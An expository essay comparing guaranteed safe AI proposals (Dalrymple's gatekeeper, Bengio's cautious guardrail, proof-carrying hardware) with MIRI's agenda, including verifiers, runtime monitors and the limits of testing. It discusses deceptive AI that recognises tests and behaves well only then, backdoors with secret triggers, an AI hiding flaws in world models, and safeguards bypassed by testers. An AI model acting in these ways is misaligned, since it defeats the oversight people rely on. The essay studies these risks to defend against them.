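Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The lowest level for world models has no explicit model, and any assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks higher. A learned system that proposes causal models is better, and people can test it by checking whether it takes the models in the scientific literature seriously enough. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are better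 still, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics are near the top.

The scale for specifications runs from no specification to a complete account of what people want in every situation. Most practical proposals fall in between and have people write explicit rules about particular harms, by hand or with an AI's help. The scale for verifiers runs from no quantitative result, through increasingly systematic testing, to converging estimates, sound bounds and proofs.

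The definition excludes the lower end of each scale. A developer who trains a system on human feedback and then runs thousands of chosen tests has no guarantee, however well the system does, because there is no explicit world model and no figure that covers the untested cases. A guarantee can also score highly on one scale and still provide little assurance. An opaque simulator, for example, counts as a world model, but a proof relative to it shows only that the system behaves well in the simulator, and nobody can inspect the simulator to see what it leaves out.

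### When the model is wrong

When the model might be wrong, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the highest chance of an error in the model at any step, given no earlier error. This bound falls quickly as n grows.

With ε at one in a million, the bound is about 0.99 for 10,000 steps and 0.37 for a million. A system that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in just under three hours and a million in about eleven and a half days. The bound is pessimistic because many errors in a model do no harm, but it shows why a guarantee is much easier to get for a short period than for a long one.

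Covering a long period with many short guarantees doesn't help by itself. If the guarantee for each of a hundred periods of 10,000 steps holds with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Short horizons help if people use the breaks to compare the model with what happened and correct it, or to stop the system if they no longer trust the model.

A computer can make the same comparison while the system is running. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme, recommends monitoring whether incoming data fit the model, especially the parts the safety proof relies on. In the tank, the model allows a temperature between 73 and 79 degrees after three steps. If the thermometer shows 81, the model is wrong, and the heater should stop even though the tank is still well below its limit. Monitoring works best for errors like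 this one, which show up before they do damage.

The system also needs a safe way to stop. Dalrymple describes the black-box simplex architecture, which pairs the main controller with a simpler backup controller. Before each action, a verifier must establish that the backup could still very likely bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't establish this, or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once.

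Suppose the backup controller turns the heater off, after which the tank can warm by up to 2 more degrees. The verifier then permits another heating step only if the thermometer shows 85 degrees or less, because 85 + 3 + 2 = 90. The proof is by induction, like the argument for binary search. At 70 degrees, the backup can keep the tank within its limit. Each permitted step leaves the tank in a state where the backup can still do so. The backup can therefore do so throughout the run, whatever the main controller proposes.

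Checking at every step also allows more heating than approving a whole plan in advance. The verifier will permit at least six steps, and as many as sixteen if the tank warms by only 1 degree each time, because it can use the actual temperature instead of assuming the worst case for every earlier step. But checking at every step requires a reliable thermometer and a verifier fast enough to keep up.

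A heater is unusually easy to make safe because it can be turned off. An aircraft in flight needs a backup that can fly it, and some situations have no safe way out. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) therefore defines an AI agent's safe set as the largest set of states from which some policy could still avoid failure. Within this set, a guardrail can always find an action that preserves safety, so it can steer the agent away from failure instead of only refusing a request. The definition relies on the agent's internal representation of its situation, so a state in the calculated safe set could still lead to failure if that representation omits a danger.

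### Proofs built into machines

Of the plans that contributed to the 2024 paper, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) relied most heavily on proof. It proposed that powerful computers should run only programs that come with a proof of their own safety. This extends proof-carrying code, a method George Necula developed in the 1990s. The supplier attaches a proof that the program meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The user doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false claim will fail the check.

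Tegmark and Omohundro define a "provably compliant system" as any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. They want to control physical devices with "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks that an action complies with a specification before the device carries it out. A graphics processor would not run uncertified code, and a drone would not fly without a proof that the flight is safe. Other contracts would govern who may change the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

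They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The molecular design AI would not design the virus without a proof that it was safe for people. If the group got the design elsewhere, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would also require proofs. The group would have to get past every one of these checks.

An opaque AI could write the programs and find the proofs, but Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful programs people finally deploy will generally not be neural networks, because these are too messy to verify. They want AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. People would still write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure they covered everything they wanted.

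The plan is most plausible where people can state exactly what they want. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to write a specification saying that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, and that meeting it would be useful in itself. The DNA machine is much harder, because it requires a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for people and a model of biology good enough to prove that a given molecule meets that definition. The plan also requires every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks.

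### Bengio's cautious committee

Bengio's approach doesn't require anyone to know the correct world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the majority might outvote the one who is right. The committee could be certain of not underestimating the danger if it always adopted the most alarming prediction. But this rule ignores how plausible each theory is, so a single far-fetched theory could be enough to block an action.

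Bengio and colleagues look for a theory that is both plausible and cautious. For each theory τ, they multiply its probability given the data by the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. They then pick the theory with the largest product and use its predicted probability of harm as the bound.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Harm it predicts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
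| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The average prediction, which is the sum of the products, is a 2.8 per cent chance of harm, so an operator with a 5 per cent limit would approve the action. The cautious theory is B, which has the largest product, so the bound is 20 per cent and the verifier blocks the action.

The bound is reliable once there are enough data to make the true theory the most probable one. The verifier chose the cautious theory because it has the largest product of probability and predicted harm. Since the cautious theory is no more probable than the true theory, it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that with independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory will eventually become the most probable, as long as it is among those considered and starts with a probability above zero.

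They don't specify when that will happen. If C is the true theory in the table, the real risk is 90 per cent and the bound of 20 per cent is far too low, because the data have so far favoured A. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for observations that depend on one another. That version holds only with a given probability, and requiring a higher probability generally loosens the bound.

This fits the 2024 definition closely. The distribution over theories is the world model, harm is the specification, and the verifier can compare the bound with an acceptable level of risk. Developers don't have to write down a rule for what counts as harm, but they need a source of data that carries information about harm, which the paper leaves to future work.

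Bengio turned this idea into a plan for a whole system, the "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million more, according to Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026).

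Such a guardrail is itself a very capable AI, so people need a reason to trust its estimates. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to provide one in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their Predictor estimates how probable a statement is given a fixed body of evidence. Most of its training data record that somebody made a claim, with details such as the source and date, rather than presenting the claim as fact. This is meant to help the Predictor explain why people say things without picking up their goals or their habit of telling others what they want to hear. Training also never rewards a prediction for the effects of using it, so it gives the Predictor no direct reason to influence the world.

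Ordinary code around the Predictor decides what to release. It calculates the ratio of the odds of harm with the answer to the odds without it, and withholds the answer if the logarithm of that ratio is above a threshold. If the risk of harm is 1 per cent without the answer and 2 per cent with it, the odds roughly double and the logarithm is about 0.7. The code can also trigger a safe fallback when it withholds an answer.

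According to the main theorem, under certain assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor that would be dangerous behind this guardrail. To be dangerous, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are very rare among the Predictors that training could produce, and that nothing in the training process favours them.

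The result depends heavily on that claim of rarity, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments but the theorem assumes. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse by people. It measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the evidence, so it would miss a danger that the evidence doesn't reveal. Separating claims from facts is central to the design, but Bengio and colleagues specify only what the method for doing this must achieve and don't provide an algorithm. The 2026 paper makes a more complete argument than the 2024 paper, but it still doesn't provide a guarantee for any existing system.

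### Dalrymple's gatekeeper

Dalrymple's design relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Finding those factors had taken Cole years, but anyone who can multiply can confirm the result. The factors are a simple example of a certificate, and the person who checks them doesn't need to trust the person who found them.

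Dalrymple applied this to AI in the plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The workflow, which Dalrymple called a gatekeeper, goes roughly as follows.

1. AI systems of about human ability help experts write a mathematical model of the setting and a safety specification. People audit every change.
2. Developers train a neural network to control the system in question, in a way that makes it easier to verify.
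3. Another AI, which may be far more capable than people, searches for a proof that the probability of an unsafe trajectory is below a stated limit under all the starting conditions that the model allows.
4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the resulting proof certificate. Operators deploy the controller only if the certificate passes.

If the proof fails, the verifier may be able to find a situation in which the controller would break the specification, and the developers can use it for further training.

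Dalrymple limited the AI that writes models to roughly human ability but allowed the AI that searches for proofs to be strongly superhuman. The likely reason is that the proof checker will catch a false proof however capable the AI that wrote it, while people have to check the models themselves, and a very capable AI could hide a flaw from them.

One of Dalrymple's sample specifications shows how people might define harm more carefully than by a maximum temperature. Let ω stand for everything the model leaves to chance. For each ω, one runs the model twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The specification is then

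P(somebody is harmed with the AI in control, but not if the AI does nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

The specification limits the harm that the AI causes without requiring it to prevent every accident. If an AI runs a power grid, for example, an injury counts against it only if the injury wouldn't have happened without the AI's decisions. An injury from a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway doesn't count.

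Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* distinguishes two uses of the same machinery. People can use it to get trustworthy products, such as a verified program, from an AI they don't fully trust. They can also put it between a dangerous AI and the world, so that only provably safe actions get through. The second use is far more demanding because the specification must cover whatever the AI might do.

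Dalrymple originally hoped for the more demanding use, and planned to show that the method worked in a narrow area, such as balancing an electricity grid, to persuade countries and companies to run superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. In a simplified model, Dalrymple found that these countries and companies might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and still allowed them more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

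The programme has since shifted towards verified products. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the decision to cancel the programme's machine learning strand. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so it no longer made sense to fund a dedicated team to develop abilities that ordinary AI systems would soon have. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives as one reason that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

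Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, rewrote the plan in May 2026. In the new version, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme no longer counts on timely international agreement to use gatekeepers and instead tries to make society more resilient. Its main goal is software that attackers can't break into. A programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, provides a good precedent. In it, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Verification on this scale used to take enormous human effort, and Ammann expects AI to reduce it. Physical systems remain a later goal, and the design for them still combines a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller.

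The pivot is mixed evidence for the original idea. AI became good at the work that was supposed to make proofs practical, and did so faster than Dalrymple had expected. But developers released powerful systems before anyone had built a gatekeeper for them, so the method can now protect people as Dalrymple first intended only if those who deploy such systems adopt it voluntarily or governments require them to.

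### One method among several

In the subtitle of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro called provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities at or above the human level). Their 2024 paper with Dalrymple and others makes a more modest claim, presenting guaranteed safe AI as part of a portfolio of methods. Ammann and Goldhaber took the same position in their interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Goldhaber called evaluations very valuable and wanted to add theoretical grounds for safety to them. As one of several layers of protection, guaranteed safe AI can be worth having even if it sometimes fails.

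Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that partial successes would be valuable. A better world model can reveal a danger even if nobody proves anything with it. A specification that covers only a few kinds of harm still rules those out, and a verifier that works only for a narrow system can make that system safe to use.

Some of this is already practical for AI agents that use software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) favours guardrails made of explicit rules that a program enforces without relying on a language model's judgement. For example, a rule might prevent an agent that handles customers' accounts from issuing a refund above a set amount, whatever the agent has read or decided. Such a rule needs hardly any world model because it concerns the action itself, not its distant effects. It can give businesses a real guarantee about that action, but it is unclear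 how many practically important requirements existing guardrails of this kind can cover.

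## What guaranteed safe AI keeps from MIRI's demand and what it changes

Guaranteed safe AI keeps much of MIRI's demand but drops the requirement that people know why the agent itself would behave well. For example, a rule that caps refunds can protect a business even if nobody understands the agent it constrains. Such a rule would not have satisfied Soares and Fallenstein, who wanted that understanding.

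| | MIRI's agenda (2014) | Guaranteed safe AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Essential, but not enough | Useful, but not enough |
| Formal statement | What it means to reason and act well | Which effects are acceptable |
| World model | Inside the agent, open to inspection | Outside the agent, open to audit |
| What people must understand | Why the system solves its problem | The model, the specification and the proof checker |
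| Program verification | Left to other researchers | Central |
| Correcting mistakes | An agent with no incentive to resist | Monitoring, time limits and a backup |

### The shared case

Both groups hold that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a system whose failure could be catastrophic, though they stress different reasons. Soares and Fallenstein worried about a search that finds plans its programmers never imagined. Dalrymple and colleagues worry more about people who deliberately attack a system once it is in use, and about a deceptive AI that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues also apply the standard more widely. MIRI's agenda was about smarter-than-human systems, but they would want a guarantee even for an AI that could only run a power grid.

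MIRI wanted designers to be able to find bad assumptions, such as a prior probability of zero, before running a system. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to write the assumptions down in a world model. Some critics object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

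Guaranteed safe AI is also meant to provide assurance to people other than an AI's designers. Regulators and the public could challenge a written specification, and rival countries could check each other's certificates without trusting each other, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities. A foreign government that suspects a designer of lying can't rely much on the designer's own understanding of the AI, however good. A certificate can help if the government can also verify that it belongs to the system actually running, which Ammann lists as an open problem in the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan.

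Both programmes require a formal statement of what people want, but guaranteed safe AI can manage with a narrower one. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Its programmers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but writing out such intentions in full seemed to them "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", so Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to learn what their operators value.

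In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple starts from the same difficulty and proposes to specify only the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. This would give people time to work on the rest. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Kolly and Segerie wrote and Dalrymple proofread, gives Dalrymple's illustration that people can protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without a deep understanding of music.

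But limits can also be hard to state. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to tell an AI to use only its own hardware without allowing it to turn its motherboard into a radio.

### Finding harm in the model

To make diamond, Soares's imaginary computer had to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, even after the model's physics changed. Similarly, a verifier can't show that a plan is harmless unless the world model represents harm or the facts that harm depends on.

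In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a commenter argued that a machine-learned model might predict the world very well, but if nobody can identify the variables that matter in it, nobody can define harm in terms of them. The commenter thought that all the interesting work lay in identifying those variables. Another participant answered that developers could train a model to predict exactly the variables that the definition of harm needs, or that people and language models could write a model that is readable from the start.

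A written model meets MIRI's requirement because whoever writes a variable for, say, the concentration of a drug in the blood knows where to find it. In guaranteed safe AI, people need an inspectable model to check an AI system's actions, whereas the diamond computer needed one to choose its own actions.

Even a written model will change as science advances. Kolly and Segerie explain that when modellers add new concepts, people may have to update the requirements they wrote earlier. They would do this with software like the tools programmers use to reapply old edits to a new version of a program. This is an easier form of the problem MIRI called ontology identification, because the diamond computer had to make the adjustment by itself. But somebody still has to make sure that "harm" means the same in the new model as in the old one.

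### What people no longer have to understand

The largest change is to the second half of MIRI's demand, that people should know precisely why a practical system can be expected to solve its problem. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a guarantee holds even if the system "remains uninterpretable". People don't have to follow the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it, and they can understand that code instead.

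MIRI argued that people who want to trust a chess program should first understand what perfect play is. Dalrymple and colleagues also use chess to explain their approach, but they draw the opposite lesson. They point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any policy that plays well, so it may be much easier to write an understandable model of the game than to understand a strong player.

They call this an empirical question whose answer may vary by field. They also mention an alternative closer to MIRI's approach, in which researchers extract an understandable policy from a neural network and prove things about it directly. Dalrymple's earlier plan was less open to this. According to Kolly and Segerie, it assumed nobody would be able to reverse-engineer an arbitrary network.

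In MIRI's 2015 post, Soares expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. In guaranteed safe AI, those components are the world model, the specification and the checker. The component that generates plans can be opaque, although it is the one MIRI most wanted to understand.

The two groups deal with deception differently. Soares and Fallenstein wanted ways of reasoning that create no incentive to deceive, rather than "systems that fail in their attempts to deceive the programmers". Under guaranteed safe AI, people could use a system that would deceive them if it could, as long as the verifier stops anything harmful.

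### Reasoning, policies and outputs

A proof can concern an agent's reasoning, its policy or a single output, and most of the proposals for guaranteed safe AI are not about single actions. The guarantee has therefore not generally moved from the agent to its outputs, although The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) described ARIA's standard as a probabilistic guarantee that no harm will result from a particular action.

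For the water tank, a proof about reasoning would show that the AI works out temperatures correctly and chooses its actions in order to keep the water below 90 degrees. A proof about the policy would show that the AI's next action is safe after every series of thermometer readings the model allows, whether the AI calculates its actions or looks them up in a list. A proof about a single output would show only that one plan, with six heating steps, is safe.

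A policy proof covers what the AI would do in situations that haven't arisen yet. An AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to do damage would therefore fail verification, provided the world model includes that chance. An AI with a bad motive would still pass if the motive never affected its actions.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the verifier checks a policy, which is a function from each history of observations and actions to the probabilities of the next action. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI computes this function. But a verifier would usually still have to analyse the network's internal settings, because it can't check every history individually.

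Elsewhere in the paper, they require only that "the AI (or the AI's output)" satisfies the specification. They also say that a core feature of the approach is that the verifier must approve any output before it affects the world.

| Version | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| The formal definition | A policy, after any history the model allows |
| Dalrymple's gatekeeper | A trained controller and its backup |
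| Self-driving car | The whole driving system, with its monitors and backup |
| Translating code from C to Rust | One translated program |
| DNA synthesis | One sequence |
| Bengio's guardrail | One proposed answer or action |

These categories overlap, because one system's output can be another system's policy. In a comment posted as davidad, Dalrymple explained that under the plan, the only argument accepted from a superintelligence would be one showing that its proposed plan, "in the form of a much smaller policy network", meets the specification in the world model. The network is an output of the superintelligence and becomes a policy when people run it.

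ARIA likewise planned to deploy an autonomous system in a critical setting under a gatekeeper, so its guarantee would have covered far more than one action. A translated program also becomes a policy when someone runs it. In all these cases, the proof would have established nothing about the AI that devised the solution.

Checking single outputs can also produce a guarantee about a policy. When the verifier checked the heater at every step, it and the backup controller kept the tank within its limit whatever the AI proposed. This guarantee covers the larger system containing the AI, but nobody has shown anything about the AI's own reasoning.

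Bengio's work on an honest Predictor comes closest to MIRI's original aim. Its main theorem concerns both the kind of system that training is likely to produce and the answers the guardrail would release.

### Program verification

Soares and Fallenstein left program verification to others, but they expected its difficulty to vary widely between systems. Existing methods might ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement. An artificial general running an entire war would be much harder to verify, because it would have far more freedom and could come up with strategies nobody expects.

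Dalrymple and colleagues made verification central, and some of their examples resemble the drone. In one, an AI translates a program, and the specification requires the new version to do the same thing as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. Other examples are closer to the general, such as an agent that devises geoengineering schemes and verifies that they would stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

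Verification can be easier for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can formally define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, though nobody knows how to formally define what it means for the car's software to recognise one correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues take this approach from earlier work by Seshia. The approach helps with MIRI's worry that there was nothing worth verifying, because people can write a useful specification of outcomes without first defining good reasoning. But they still need a model that connects the system's actions to those outcomes.

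### Delegating the work to AI

Verification used to require so much expert labour that few people could do it. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to do much of that work by drafting models, suggesting specifications and finding proofs. MIRI had warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it was, and against delegating any AI problem to a highly intelligent system with incentives to deceive people. These warnings apply more strongly to some of these tasks than to others.

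The case for MIRI's ban on delegating to a deceiver is weakest for proofs. People know exactly what a valid proof is, and the checker will reject an invalid one whatever its author's motives. The ban is therefore too strict where a simple program can check the answer. MIRI, however, was concerned with questions such as what good reasoning is, for which nobody had a checker.

Specifications are harder to delegate, because a valid proof doesn't show that the theorem means what people intended. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal statements. The method accepts a translation as correct if another AI can prove it and it helps to prove other results, as the original statement did. This indirect test of meaning may work well in mathematics, which has a huge stock of connected theorems, but there is no comparable stock of theorems about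 harm.

In another of their examples, an AI would study old software, infer what it was supposed to do and write a verified replacement. The people who depend on the software would help write the specification. If they left this to the AI, it would decide what problem to solve, and MIRI thought people had to know that for themselves.

Models may be the hardest part to audit, because the auditor has to notice what they leave out. An AI that wanted to mislead people could write a model that omits something as obscure as the radio signals in Layzell's laboratory, and every proof would still pass the checker.

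The proposed safeguards follow MIRI's warning quite closely. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, said that a superintelligence's argument for its plan should contain "nothing normative". People should decide what is acceptable earlier, while drafting the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training the proof-finding AI only on mathematics and computer science, and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It would then know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it.

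Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan divides the labour the same way. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to concentrate on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann wants better tools to help them find hidden assumptions and cases where a specification gives the wrong result. AI will presumably provide some of that help too, so people will need reasons to trust that help that don't depend on the proof checker.

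### When the output is another AI

A small checker avoids the Löbian obstacle for single outputs because it only confirms that each step of a proof follows the rules of its formal system, T. People have to believe that what T proves about safety is true, but T doesn't have to prove this about itself.

The obstacle can return if the action is to build another AI that will act without supervision and take only actions it can prove safe in T. A proof in T that building this AI is safe would have to show that any action proved safe in T is in fact safe. The same requirement arose for the successors of MIRI's proof-based agent.

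People could avoid this problem by passing every new AI's actions through the original checker, so that nobody has to prove in advance what the AI will do. This works only if the AI cannot bypass the checker.

Most AI systems don't act only on what they can prove, so Löb's theorem wouldn't apply to them directly. They would still face the more general difficulty that Soares and Fallenstein described, which is that nobody can list in advance everything a smarter successor will do.

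Dalrymple's earlier plan involved one AI creating others. Kolly and Segerie explain that the verified top-level policy would write goals for narrower agents, which developers would train in detailed simulations of small parts of the world. The top-level policy might run for a week and each narrower agent for a minute. If an agent failed to shut down in time, its reward would turn negative.

Agents like these are much more limited than the policy that directs them, so verifying them should be easier than verifying a smarter successor. The plan can therefore avoid the worst of MIRI's problem as long as each AI builds only simpler ones, but not if people want the verified AI to design its own replacement.

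### Resemblance and descent

The two programmes could be similar because one influenced the other or because both drew on older ideas. The 2024 paper's references are some evidence of influence. Dalrymple and colleagues don't cite MIRI's 2014 agenda, but they cite a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction. They use it as an example of work that could make an AI safer without ensuring that it behaves safely. They also include Yudkowsky's 2001 work on "friendly AI" in a list of early warnings that begins with Samuel Butler in 1863.

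Dalrymple's approach to correction differed from MIRI's. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an agent that would shut down when somebody pressed a button, without trying to cause or prevent the press. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple proposed a timer instead, as a way to bypass the problem.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's work is a stronger link between MIRI's research and guaranteed safe AI. MIRI used the name "naturalized induction" for the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it, and Kosoy promises a formal theory of this in the subtitle of a 2021 article. Her wider framework, infra-Bayesianism, lets a reasoner plan for the worst case among many possible models when it can't give each a probability. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple's earlier plan relied on this framework for its world model. In the 2024 paper, it is only one of several ways to represent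 such uncertainty.

There were personal links too. Skalse had co-written a paper on the risks of learned optimisation with Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. Some of the influence ran the other way. Besides Omohundro, Soares and Fallenstein's agenda cites Stuart Russell and Joseph Halpern, who also became co-authors of the GS AI paper. Both publications cite a 2012 paper on containing an AI that only answers questions. This suggests that the two groups shared a literature to which members of both had contributed.

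The overall design mostly came from outside MIRI. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss formal verification, program synthesis, automated planning and safety engineering as related fields. They claim no novelty for separating the model, the specification and the verifier. They say that the General Problem Solver, an early AI program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961, was arguably the first to do so.

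In the acknowledgements, Dalrymple credits Eric Drexler with the idea of a safe AI system with separate parts for specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) argues against merging planning, action and auditing "into a single opaque process". Kolly and Segerie write that Dalrymple's earlier plan took its name and many of its high-level ideas from Drexler, and that the result would work more like an international organisation than a single agent. MIRI's theory, by contrast, was mostly about how a single agent should reason.

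MIRI's influence on guaranteed safe AI is therefore clearest in some of the later programme's concerns and in part of the mathematics behind Dalrymple's plan. The later programme differs most from MIRI's in its use of a separate checker, which lets people use an AI they don't understand. This feature has a documented source in Drexler's work and a long history in formal methods.

Three disputes remain. The case for either programme depends on the claim that testing can't provide enough confidence, and the machine learning researchers who advised Open Philanthropy were more willing to rely on experience. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach also assumes that checked outputs are safe even when they come from an AI with unknown goals, an assumption MIRI's researchers had reason to doubt. Even if that works in principle, someone still has to produce models, specifications and proofs good enough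 for real AI systems.

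## How much confidence testing can give

MIRI and the proponents of guaranteed safe AI agree that testing can't give people enough confidence in a dangerous system. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 300 such trials, the limit is about 1 per cent. A limit of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails.

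Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles, as long as it keeps driving in the same kind of conditions. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete the test without a failure 37 per cent of the time, and one that fails twice as often would do so 14 per cent of the time. With 95 per cent confidence, we can conclude only that the car fails less than three times per million miles on average.

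More driving would help. A thousand cars that each cover 100 miles a day would reach three million miles in a month, but it is harder to make sure those miles resemble the ones people will drive later.

### Conditions the tests leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars after getting used to them. The million clean miles would then have been driven in traffic conditions that no longer exist. They expect powerful AI to change its surroundings in this way, so they think people should assume that conditions will shift. Testers can also leave out a condition without knowing it, as Bird and Layzell's circuits showed.

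The arithmetic also fails against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a chatbot's safety rules. A tester who tries three million random prompts has a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it, but an attacker can search for it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways round ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

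Testers can also attack systems themselves, and this has helped. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the time testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

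Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a backdoor can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know the signal.

They also cite bridges, which collapsed frequently in the 1870s but later failed at a rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper theory of civil engineering. This is a good example of theory giving engineers something that experience alone had not. But materials and inspection presumably improved as well, and 0.4 per cent per decade is still 4,000 failures per million bridges.

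### Layers and safety cases

Dalrymple and colleagues ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The evidence can be empirical, theoretical or both, so developers can include test results.

Reasoning about how a system's parts fail can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose that two detectors each miss at most one dangerous input in a thousand, and that they fail independently. Both will then miss the same input at most once in a million. Testers can establish each detector's rate with about 3,000 trials without a miss, so they need about 6,000 trials instead of the three million needed to test the pair directly. (Each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 per cent.) Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to do this calculation for systems with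 many parts.

This reduction in testing is valid only if the detectors fail independently. If one dangerous input in 10,000 gets past both detectors for the same reason, the true rate is at least a hundred times the calculated one, and testers who run both detectors on the same 3,000 inputs probably won't see this happen. Someone therefore has to argue from how the detectors work that they share no such weakness. This kind of safety case needs some of the understanding that MIRI wanted, but only of how the parts can fail.

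Dewey had a different reason for relying on experience. He thought some informative failures would probably come early. His argument depends on people noticing those failures, surviving them and understanding them well enough to prevent worse ones, not on a tight limit on the failure rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Both arguments for testing are weaker if a system behaves well only when somebody is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish such a system from an aligned one. If both systems are certain to pass every test, then by Bayes' rule even three million passes leave the odds between them unchanged. The result also covers a system that does not intend to deceive but has learned habits that work on test questions.

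Real models don't recognise every test, so testers have a chance of catching one that hides its misbehaviour. A model that recognises 99 per cent of tests and misbehaves in the rest has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests. A more cautious model, which misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, might pass any number. The confidence that testing can give therefore depends on how well models recognise tests and what they do when they are unsure.

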